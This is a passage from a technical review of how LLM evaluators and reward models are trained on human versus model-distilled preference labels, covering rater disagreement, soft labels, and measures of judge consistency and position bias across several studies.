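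Differences between the original studies and evaluator training also limit the comparison. The studies' formulas used a handful of numerical cues, while a language model reads the whole text and can learn a judge's useful exceptions or memorise the noise. The studies also had a diagnosis or a later rating to test against, and many questions put to a chatbot have no such outcome. It is also uncertain how much the judges' expertise contributed. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Dawes reported that a formula giving every cue equal weight reached a correlation of 0.34 on Goldberg's data, better than the models of the clinicians, so at least some of the models' advantage over the clinicians came from using any consistent formula.

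## Disagreement between people that is not error

The argument for distilled labels assumes that every difference between raters is error. *Preference learning in shades of gray* makes the same assumption in its claim that a split between annotators who value detailed explanations and those who value strict refusals "introduces noise into the training data". If the assumption is wrong, replacing ten divided raters with one consistent teacher model removes some people's views along with the noise, and the evaluator becomes more consistent partly because those views are missing.

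### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, searched two datasets for pairs of chatbot answers on which raters disagreed. Some of the disagreements look like mistakes. In one case, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory, and one answer suggested the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not solve the problem. A rater who doesn't know that may prefer this answer, and would presumably change their mind if told.

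Other disagreements come from an unclear task. A user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Even when people read a request the same way, their tastes still differ, for example in how long an answer should be. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53. People also disagree about what a model ought to do at all, because their values differ. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer said there were none, and the other listed some.

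Averaging many votes corrects only accidental errors. A clearer request would resolve the disagreement about the database, and knowing who is asking might resolve the one about the necklace. But people who agree on all the facts about pets can still disagree about whether it is acceptable to hit them.

Some votes may not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotations on a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that the task itself can shape, to responses that reflect no preference. A rater who has to choose between two equally good answers may pick one arbitrarily, and votes like that do behave as noise.

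### Ten causes and their shares

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Both datasets had previously been public only in aggregated form, and the released version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

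The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 pairs per dataset that people disagreed on. Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
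| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The number of divided pairs doesn't establish this, because random mistakes alone could produce as many as MultiPref contains. If four raters each independently picked the better answer 82% of the time, the accuracy implied by the 70% agreement in RMB, they would disagree on about 55% of pairs.

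The conclusion depends on the causes of disagreement, which the researchers assigned themselves. Three of them independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset and reached a kappa of just under 0.6, so they also disagreed fairly often. Two answers can also differ in length without that difference causing the raters to disagree. A better test would be to show the same people the same pairs again some weeks later, since their preferences should persist but their mistakes usually should not. The near-duplicate ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found come close to such a test. Most of those in PRISM were fairly similar, but enough differed to suggest a good deal of noise.

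Some evidence favours the premise that disagreement is noise. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a company improved its chatbot characters, three people judged which of two replies was more engaging. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair, or on all the conflicting labels, still did well on test pairs where all three people agreed, so the conflicts evidently did not stop the models from learning what people agree on. However, a unanimous test set contains few cases that depend on taste, so it can't show whether the models also learned anything about those.

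### How evaluators treat divided cases

A wide gap between the scores a reward model gives two responses means a confident preference, so the gap should be small on pairs that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how well the gap identified pairs with serious disagreement. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair with serious disagreement has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair with agreement, so guessing scores 0.5. Models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger reward models trained outside the study scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

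Prompted evaluators were no better at recognising when people disagreed. With a widely used judging prompt, an LLM named a winner on 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and on 73.8% of the divided ones. It named a winner on only 42.6% of the pairs that most raters had called a tie, so it could recognise two equally good answers to some extent. In HelpSteer2 it named a winner a little less often on divided pairs (57.3%) than on agreed ones (64.6%). Naming a winner on a divided pair isn't always wrong, because a three-to-one vote counts as divided but has a clear majority.

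The evaluator's preferences followed a pattern, though. When raters disagreed over whether a model should have complied or refused, the evaluator chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and the rest were ties. Between two refusals, it preferred those that offered a solution or suggested professional help over those that only said the model couldn't comply. For ambiguous requests, it gave answers that covered several readings an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant.

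Such habits affect published rankings. Zhang and colleagues used one of their own models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that an LLM scores. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's evaluator preferred the compliant answer every time. A developer who deliberately trained a model to refuse such requests loses points on each one.

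### Twenty-five ratings per answer

Three to five raters are too few to show how opinions are distributed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. It compared the average human rating with the scores of six reward models and two prompted evaluators, GPT-4o and a later version of Prometheus, each used with two rubrics. The correlations below are averages over the models.

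| Answers included | Reward models | LLM evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 80% most alike in average rating, chosen within each request | 0.316 | 0.268 |
| The 80% most alike, chosen across all requests | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| The 40% most alike, chosen across all requests | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| The 60 most disputed, by entropy | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| The 60 most disputed, by share outside the majority | 0.322 | 0.281 |
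| The 60 most disputed, by Fleiss' kappa | 0.168 | 0.326 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models match people less well where answers are similar in quality or where raters disagree. The result for disagreement depends on how disagreement is measured. The reward models' correlation with human ratings roughly halves on disputed answers when the measure is entropy, which is how evenly the ratings spread over the five grades. It hardly changes when the measure is the share of raters outside the majority, and the LLM evaluators do slightly better on disputed answers than overall when the measure is Fleiss' kappa. The result is also uncertain because a correlation based on 60 answers has a standard error of about 0.13.

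The fall for similar answers is larger, but much of it follows from the arithmetic of correlation. When the human averages vary less, there is less for a model to predict. If the spread of the averages shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, and the models are exactly as good as before, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

If the averages follow a bell curve, keeping the most similar 80% gives a $u$ of about 0.66, and keeping the most similar 40% gives about 0.30. The reward models' 0.330 would then fall to 0.23 and 0.10 without any change in their ability. The measured values were 0.183 and 0.096. The models are probably not much worse at judging similar answers, but their scores are still very weak predictors of which of several good answers people will like.

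This matters for the choice of teacher. When GPT-4o was asked to score overall quality, the differences between its scores correlated with people's preferences at 0.239 over all 500 pairs. The correlation was 0.054 without the fifth of pairs that people disagreed about least. The same arithmetic applies here, since the removed pairs had the clearest winners. But a developer who used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to label the remaining pairs would have obtained labels almost unrelated to the average human preference.

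### Six votes against four

Suppose ten people compare the two pasta answers, and six prefer the long answer B while four prefer the short answer A. A majority label gives B a probability of 1. A single verdict from a teacher model also gives one answer a probability of 1, whether B or A. A soft label gives B a probability of 0.6.

The Brier score compares these targets. It is the squared difference between a stated probability $p$ that B wins and the actual outcome $y$, which is 1 if the next rater prefers B and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If a share $q$ of people prefer B, the expected score is

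$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.6$, the last term is 0.24. Nobody can get below that, because the next rater's choice is uncertain. The other term is the penalty for stating the wrong share.

| Target | Stated probability for B | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| No opinion either way | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Teacher that is 90% confident in B | 0.9 | 0.33 |
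| Majority label, or a teacher's verdict for B | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Teacher's verdict for A | 0.0 | 0.60 |

When people are narrowly divided, using the majority answer as the label gives a larger error than assigning equal probability to each answer, even though the majority answer is more popular. An evaluator trained on many such labels treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one, and later training may amplify the majority's view further.

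Soft labels are imprecise when there are few raters. If six of ten raters choose a label, the standard error of that share is about 0.15, so the true share could easily be a half or three quarters. With only three raters from a population that splits six to four, all three would agree 28% of the time, and the soft label would then be as overconfident as a majority vote.

A teacher model's stated probability usually reflects its own uncertainty, which may not match the share of people who agree. A teacher may report 95% confidence that response B is better because it is nearly certain that B meets the criteria in its prompt, even though four people in ten would prefer A. On a hard mathematics problem, it may report 60% because it can't work out the solution, although every mathematician would pick the same answer. A developer can instead ask the teacher to predict what share of people would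 choose B, but checking that prediction requires real votes.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

The simplest way to keep the minority's votes is to train on each person's label separately. With six votes for B and four for A, the total training loss is

$$-6\log p - 4\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. In principle, then, individual labels teach an evaluator the same thing as a soft label. In practice this was not enough for Zhang and colleagues. Reward models trained on every annotator's label still scored 0.438 and 0.489 at detecting divided pairs, no better than those trained on majority labels.

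One possible reason is that a single gap between scores can't distinguish answers people rate as equal from answers they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer, which gives the difference between two answers a bell-shaped distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 as a strong preference. If two answers have equal means and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will, and 23% will strongly prefer each side. These models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 at detecting divided pairs, and they predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary models did. A related model that predicts the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2,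 which is better than guessing but still weak. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work with soft labels from several annotators.

Unlike these models, a per-annotator model records who holds which view, because it learns a separate prediction for each rater. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) credits Davani and colleagues (2022) with showing that, on subjective tasks, such models recover minority perspectives that a majority vote loses. It also cites work from 2023 on statements about a particular group of people. If that group is a minority among the raters, the majority vote may be wrong in the same direction every time.

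Keeping dissenting ratings can also change the behaviour of the model that developers eventually train. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) fine-tuned language models on human ratings combined in five ways. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with all ratings kept, by 0.229 with averaged ratings, by 0.158 with a majority vote and by only 0.039 with unanimous cases alone. Keeping only unanimous cases presumably also left less training data, so the comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative. These models were not evaluators, which might respond differently.

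Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained evaluators to predict the share of a population that would prefer B. They tried two methods, each with a budget of 50,000 votes. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 questions with ten votes each, and the evaluator learned to reproduce a soft label based on the ten votes. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 questions with one vote each, and the reward was one minus the Brier score, $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted share and $y$ is the vote. The average reward is highest when the evaluator predicts the true share, so it can learn shares from single votes. The table gives the mean squared error between the predicted and actual shares for two base models.

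| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated confidence | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Untrained, share of 30 repeated runs | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Untrained, confidence rescaled by one fitted number | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned on soft labels | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Running an untrained evaluator 30 times and counting its votes did not reproduce the spread in the population. Rescaling its confidence took much less compute than training and worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on soft labels, or better for Gemma. Reinforcement learning did best, and raised Gemma's agreement with the majority choice from 78% to 87%. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage over fine-tuning to training on more distinct questions. This fits the earlier point about spreading labels over similar questions, but the two methods also train the model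 differently, which may explain part of the advantage.

The main weakness of this study is that Gemini-2.5-Flash cast all the votes, playing a randomly chosen persona each time. The results therefore show that an evaluator can learn a distribution of votes, but that distribution was one model's imitation of human variety. The only test against people used PandaLM's test set, where the trained Gemma matched the human majority on 73.2% of items, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That set excludes hard cases, so it is a poor test of how well an evaluator predicts disagreement.

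Other methods learn from the distribution of real human ratings. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains evaluators to match this distribution. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) adjusts the evaluator's internal activations as it runs, without changing its weights, using corrections learned from human ratings. Both need several human ratings per item, an expense that distilled labels are meant to avoid.

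### The case for a single standard

Some questions have one right answer, whatever most raters believe. If six out of ten raters believe that oil in the water keeps pasta from sticking, a soft label of 0.6 records their mistake, and an evaluator trained on it will learn to reward that mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels where raters tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer.

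Safety rules also need a definite verdict. If a model refuses a dangerous request 60% of the time as a compromise between raters, anyone it refuses can ask again. For conflicts between being helpful and being harmless, the same textbook recommends writing guidelines for a specific policy and labelling according to its rules. Zhang and colleagues mention a stricter policy, under which a model refuses if any user thinks it should. With ten raters, one objection then outweighs nine approvals. A developer who wants a single verdict under that policy still needs the individual votes, because a majority label would hide the objection.

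Supporters of written criteria can also argue that the criteria make a choice of values visible. A majority vote makes such choices too, but the outcome depends on whom the developer hired. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that the method of aggregation determines which interpretations the model is trained on. When a developer writes down that a model should refuse certain requests, outsiders can object to the rule and the developer can change it. This is a good argument for criteria, but it supports distilled labels only to the extent that the criteria determine the teacher's verdicts. In cases the criteria don't cover, the verdicts depend on the teacher's own unwritten leanings.

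Grading criteria often don't specify where one grade ends and the next begins. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) used programs to grade how relevant passages were to a search topic, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. Adding sixteen human labels per topic to the written guidelines raised agreement by 0.096 to 0.166 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, and the labels also removed most of the programs' tendency to grade too high. This is probably because the guidelines described the grades without showing where the assessors had drawn the boundaries between them. A few individual labels can show where those boundaries are, although another assessor might have drawn them elsewhere.

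## Consistency, and why it is neither accuracy nor impartiality

An evaluator trained on uniform labels may well become more consistent, but consistency covers several properties that researchers measure differently. An evaluator can have one of these properties without the others, and even an evaluator with all of them can be wrong.

### Four kinds of consistency

An evaluator is consistent across repeated runs if it gives the same verdict each time it receives the same input. Verdicts can vary because language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Researchers repeat a comparison many times and report the flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. If an evaluator prefers one answer in 43 of 50 runs and the other in 7, its flip rate is 14%. Some papers instead report test–retest reliability, a coefficient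 that equals 1 when every run gives the same verdict.

Consistency across answer orders means that the same answer wins whether it comes first or second. Researchers show the evaluator each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes a stricter measure called consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the evaluator is right in both orders. Random guessing scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on consistent accuracy.

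The order test also sets an upper limit on accuracy. If one answer is better and the winner changes with the order, one of the two verdicts is wrong. So an evaluator that flips on 30% of pairs is wrong in at least 15% of its verdicts. But an evaluator that never flips can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

An evaluator is consistent across scoring formats when its scores for single answers match its choices between pairs. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent. The model gave two shortened versions of a sentence a 6 and an 8 when it scored them separately, but rated them as tied when it compared them.

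Evaluators are consistent with each other when they give the same verdict on the same item. Researchers measure an evaluator's agreement with people in the same way.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two evaluators that ignore the answers completely will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

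Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two evaluators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one gives each verdict.

Suppose two evaluators mark answers as pass or fail and agree on 80% of them. If each passes half of the answers, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. If each passes about 82% of the answers, chance agreement rises to 70%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.33. The same 80% reflects much less skill in the second case, because two evaluators passing answers at random at that rate would already agree on about 70% of them.

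### Always the first answer, always the longer answer

An evaluator that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every run, so its test–retest reliability is perfect. But swapping the answers changes the winner on every pair, and its accuracy over both orders is exactly 50%.

An evaluator that always picks the longer answer passes the repeated-run test and the order test. If it scores single answers by counting their words, its scores always match its choices, and two copies of it agree with a kappa of 1. It is consistent in all four ways but still biased toward long answers. In the pasta case, it picks B every time, even with the olive oil. Its accuracy depends only on how often the longer answer in the test set is the better one.

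A less consistent evaluator can be more useful. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. An evaluator that always picks the longer answer is then right 80% of the time and gives the same verdicts on every run. A second evaluator has an 80% chance of being right on each pair, with independent errors in each run. Two of its runs agree only 68% of the time, but a majority vote over eleven runs is right about 99% of the time. Voting leaves the length-based evaluator at 80% because its runs are all identical.

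### JudgeLM

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) measured order consistency in evaluators trained on distilled labels. They collected 105,000 questions, had 11 language models answer them, and paired the answers at random. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and explained its scores, for about $4,000. They then fine-tuned Vicuna models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on up to 100,000 of these judgements and kept 5,000 questions for testing.

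For each test pair, Zhu and colleagues recorded whether the verdict changed when they swapped the order of the two answers, and whether the change favoured the first or the second position. They also counted changes to or from a tie.

| Evaluator | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured first position | Favoured second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | – | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.1% |
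| 7B, 3,500 labels | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| 7B, 3,500 labels, with swapped copies | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 7B, 10,000 labels | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| 7B, 100,000 labels | 83.7% | 82.6% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| 33B, 100,000 labels | 90.1% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| 33B, with all of the paper's methods | 89.0% | 91.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The small student strongly favoured the first answer, while GPT-4 slightly favoured the second, so the student did not copy its position bias from GPT-4's labels. The bias more likely came from the base model, and it shrank as the number of labels grew.

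To reduce position bias further, Zhu and colleagues added a copy of each training example with the two answers swapped. This raised order consistency by 5.4 points but agreement with GPT-4 by only 0.6 points. Nearly tripling the number of labels improved order consistency by about as much, and it also raised agreement with GPT-4 by 3.0 points.

Swapping works because the new label comes from a rule instead of from GPT-4. If GPT-4 preferred answer A, the rule keeps A as the winner when the answers switch positions, although GPT-4 itself would have changed its verdict in about 14% of cases. If GPT-4 chose an answer only because it came second, the mistake stays in the data, but that answer now wins once from each position, so the student cannot learn from it to favour a position. If the original order was random, swapping turns position bias in the labels into noise about the answers' quality.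 This helps to explain how a student can be more order-consistent than its teacher.

Zhu and colleagues also tried putting the explanation before the scores. This removed most of the evaluator's lean towards one position, reducing the gap between changes favouring the first position and changes favouring the second from 13.1 points to 4.5, but consistency rose by less than one point. Consistency also depended on the format of the input. A student trained without reference answers was 73.5% consistent when tested without them and 67.8% consistent when tested with them. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references raised consistency on the test with references to 81.2%.

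The 33-billion-parameter student also agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did on PandaLM's human-labelled test set (75.2% of items against 66.5%), so here the student was both more consistent and more accurate than its teacher. But Zhu and colleagues did not train a comparable evaluator on human labels. Their results show that more GPT-4 labels improve consistency, and more human labels might too. The swapped copies would work equally well with human labels, because the rule for swapping a label doesn't depend on who wrote it.

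### Separating the labels from the constraint

JudgeLM learned by imitating its teacher's text, which is no longer the usual method. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* describes reinforcement learning that rewards the judge for matching the preference label as the dominant approach in 2026. Two 2025 studies of this approach give better evidence on where gains in consistency come from.

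In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing evaluator, and built about 10,000 answer pairs from mathematics and logic questions with known answers. They trained one version of the evaluator to imitate a teacher's written judgements of these pairs, using Llama-3.1-70B as the teacher. They trained other versions by reinforcement learning, with labels from the answer keys. They tested the evaluators on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

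| Further training | Right in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% |
| Imitating the teacher's judgements | 42.9% | 62.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, both orders as separate examples | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, both orders linked | 56.9% | 81.1% |

Imitating distilled judgements lowered both consistency and accuracy. The comparison changed both the labels and the training method, so it doesn't prove that the teacher's labels caused the drop. Xu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's text was too unlike the student's own, and that the teacher's ability limited what the student could learn. A stronger teacher might have produced a better student.

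The last three rows use the same answer keys, so the differences between them come from how training handled order. In the linked version, the evaluator produced 16 judgements in each order. The algorithm compared the reward for each judgement with the average for its own order and with the average over both orders. This raised consistency by 7.7 points over the one-order version and also raised accuracy, without any new labels.

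Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *J1* that a constraint can improve consistency without improving ordinary accuracy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 22,000 answer pairs whose labels followed from how they made the pairs. For mathematics, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. For other questions, it was a model's answer to an altered version of the question. The table gives results on PPE Correctness, a large set of questions with known answers.

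| Training | Right, answers in one order | Right in both orders | Winner changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, reward only if both verdicts are right | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the model both orders made almost no difference on this test, but it reduced flips on JudgeBench from 32.9% to 27.7%. Making the reward depend on both orders cut flips by eight points but did not raise accuracy in a single order. About half of the pairs that stopped flipping became right in both orders, and the rest became wrong in both. *MJ1* (2026) has since applied a similar reward to an evaluator of images and text.

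In the same study, EvalPlanner, an earlier evaluator trained from the same base model on the same pairs, was more consistent than J1 but less accurate. It gave different verdicts in the two orders on 25.7% of pairs, compared with 36.8% for the version of J1 trained on both orders. Its accuracy in a single order was 53.0%, barely above guessing, compared with 59.2% for J1. It was wrong in both orders on about a third of pairs.

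Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each answer separately, so there is no order to swap. It gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of the pairs and scored the better answer higher in 53.8%, ten points above the best pairwise version. The ties are a drawback of this design, since a pairwise evaluator has to pick one answer.

### FairJudge

Yang and colleagues set out to train an evaluator whose scores agree with its choices between pairs. They started from the JudgeLM data, so GPT-4's scores are the source of many of the labels, and created about 16,000 training examples. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters then went through three stages of training:

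- It imitated written judgements that followed an explicit rubric.
- It learned to prefer a stronger teacher's judgements over biased ones from a weaker evaluator. The examples varied the answers' order, length and format.
- It received rewards for correct scores and correct pairwise verdicts on the same material.

On the paper's own benchmark of about 1,000 items, agreement between the model's scores and its choices rose from 60.6% before training to 65.5% after. Neither Qwen2.5-72B nor DeepSeek-V3, both far larger, exceeded 54%. The improvement is probably real, but the trained model, FairJudge, still gives scores that conflict with its choices on about a third of the items. The benchmark also comes from the same data pipeline as the training examples, which favours FairJudge over the other models.

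To find out what each stage contributed, Yang and colleagues removed one at a time and measured agreement with the reference labels.

| Version | PandaLM test set (human labels) | JudgeLM test set | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| Without imitation | 74.1% | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Without preference training | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| Without the final reward stage | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |
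| All three stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

Each stage improves agreement with the labels. However, the paper doesn't report how often scores and choices agreed in the reduced versions, so the ablations cannot show which stage produced the five-point gain in consistency.

The design of the reward makes the gain even harder to attribute. Yang and colleagues call it a consistency reward, but for pairwise verdicts it compares the evaluator's choice with the reference scores, not with the evaluator's own scores. It gives the full reward when the evaluator picks the answer with the higher reference score. An evaluator that learned the labels perfectly would therefore be consistent across formats because the labels are. Much of the improvement may come from standardising GPT-4's judgements so that one pair of scores determines both targets. A fair test would train one model on those labels without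 the pairwise reward and another with a reward for agreeing with its own scores, then measure how consistent each is across formats.

### Twenty-one prompted evaluators

Two studies from June 2026 measured consistency in general-purpose models not specially trained as evaluators. In the larger study, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They set the temperature to 0 and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. The table gives results for five of the models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with human verdicts. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that go to the first answer.

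| Model | Test–retest reliability | Winner changes with order | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable model in the study and had the largest position bias, so it partly resembles the evaluator that always picks the first answer. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often when the answers were swapped, but it had little overall lean towards either position, and its verdicts varied more between identical runs. Running MiniMax several times would probably remove some of these changes, but this wouldn't help with Qwen because it would return the same verdicts.

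The published bias figures may not follow the stated definition exactly. Without ties, the share of wins for the first answer cannot differ from 0.5 by more than half the flip rate, which for Qwen is 0.095. Ties or a different scaling must account for any bias above that limit. Qwen's flips can't be random variation between runs, because its repeated verdicts were almost identical.

Most models' verdicts were less stable on harder comparisons. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, although the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fell to about 2%. Norman and colleagues also found that the correlation between verdicts and differences in answer length was below 0.011 for every model. That is surprisingly low, because longer answers are sometimes better, so even an impartial evaluator should show some correlation. They tested only one rubric and warn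 against concluding that length bias has disappeared.

The paper's most prominent finding is that raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for all 21 models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because people could choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. But if chance agreement ($p_e$) were one third, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, only 8 points lower.

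Most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa probably comes from ties. The raw figure of 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67% over all the pairs, so the 85% overstates how well the model matched people. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

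### Fifty runs of the same comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied fewer models in more detail. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. They also scored each answer separately 50 times. On average, 86% of the runs matched the most common verdict for their question. The typical question had a flip rate of about 5%, but one reached 56%.

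The two evaluators' most common verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. The 76% is not directly comparable with the 86%, because each verdict summarises 50 runs, which averages out most of the random variation. By a rough calculation from the flip rates, two single runs of the same evaluator would agree about 80% of the time. Single runs of different evaluators would probably agree less than 76% of the time. With 29 questions, the 76% has a standard error of about 8 points.

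Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so the 86% combines random variation with the effect of order. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

The scores did not always support the choices. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average difference between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for one evaluator and 0.36 for the other, while a single answer's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A choice between two answers can therefore look decisive even when the same model's scores barely distinguish them. The choice and the scores may still be compatible, since a direct comparison may reveal a difference too small to appear in whole-number scores.

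### What carries over to trained evaluators

The measures apply to any evaluator, but the rates from these two studies do not, because neither study tested a model fine-tuned to evaluate. Some trained evaluators also pass two of the tests by design. A reward model that outputs a number does no random sampling, so it gives practically the same score every time, and if it scores answers one by one, their order cannot affect the scores. It would pass both tests even if it scored answers only by their word count. For such a model, only tests of accuracy and of particular biases are informative.

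The studies are more relevant to choosing a teacher. A student can average out random variation in a teacher's verdicts, and adding copies of the training examples with the answer order swapped removes much of the position bias, but neither affects disagreement between teachers. If GPT-4o-mini labelled one training set and GPT-4.1-mini another, the two students could both be highly consistent and still disagree on many close comparisons.

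A teacher's results on one benchmark may not predict the quality of its labels elsewhere. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Training on judgements from an earlier Llama model of the same size made Xu and colleagues' evaluator worse on JudgeBench, perhaps partly because that teacher was also weak on questions of correctness.

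## Biases measured in evaluators trained on human and on model-made labels

Equally consistent evaluators can differ in how much length, confident wording or a reported majority opinion affects their judgements. It is hard to tell whether human or distilled labels lead to less of this bias, because published evaluators also differ in their base models, training questions, amount of data and label format. Most comparisons mix several of these differences, but a few isolate a narrower effect, such as that of adding written reasons.

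### FLAMe on the CoBBLEr test

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, trained the evaluator FLAMe on 5.3 million human judgements from 102 tasks. In one task the evaluator picks the better of two answers, and in another it decides whether an article supports everything in its summary. The team left out datasets with labels from models such as GPT-4, so FLAMe's labels are not distilled. They standardised the data by writing instructions for each task and converting everything to a single text format, which took three to four hours per dataset. The base model was Google's PaLM-2-24B, which has 24 billion parameters.

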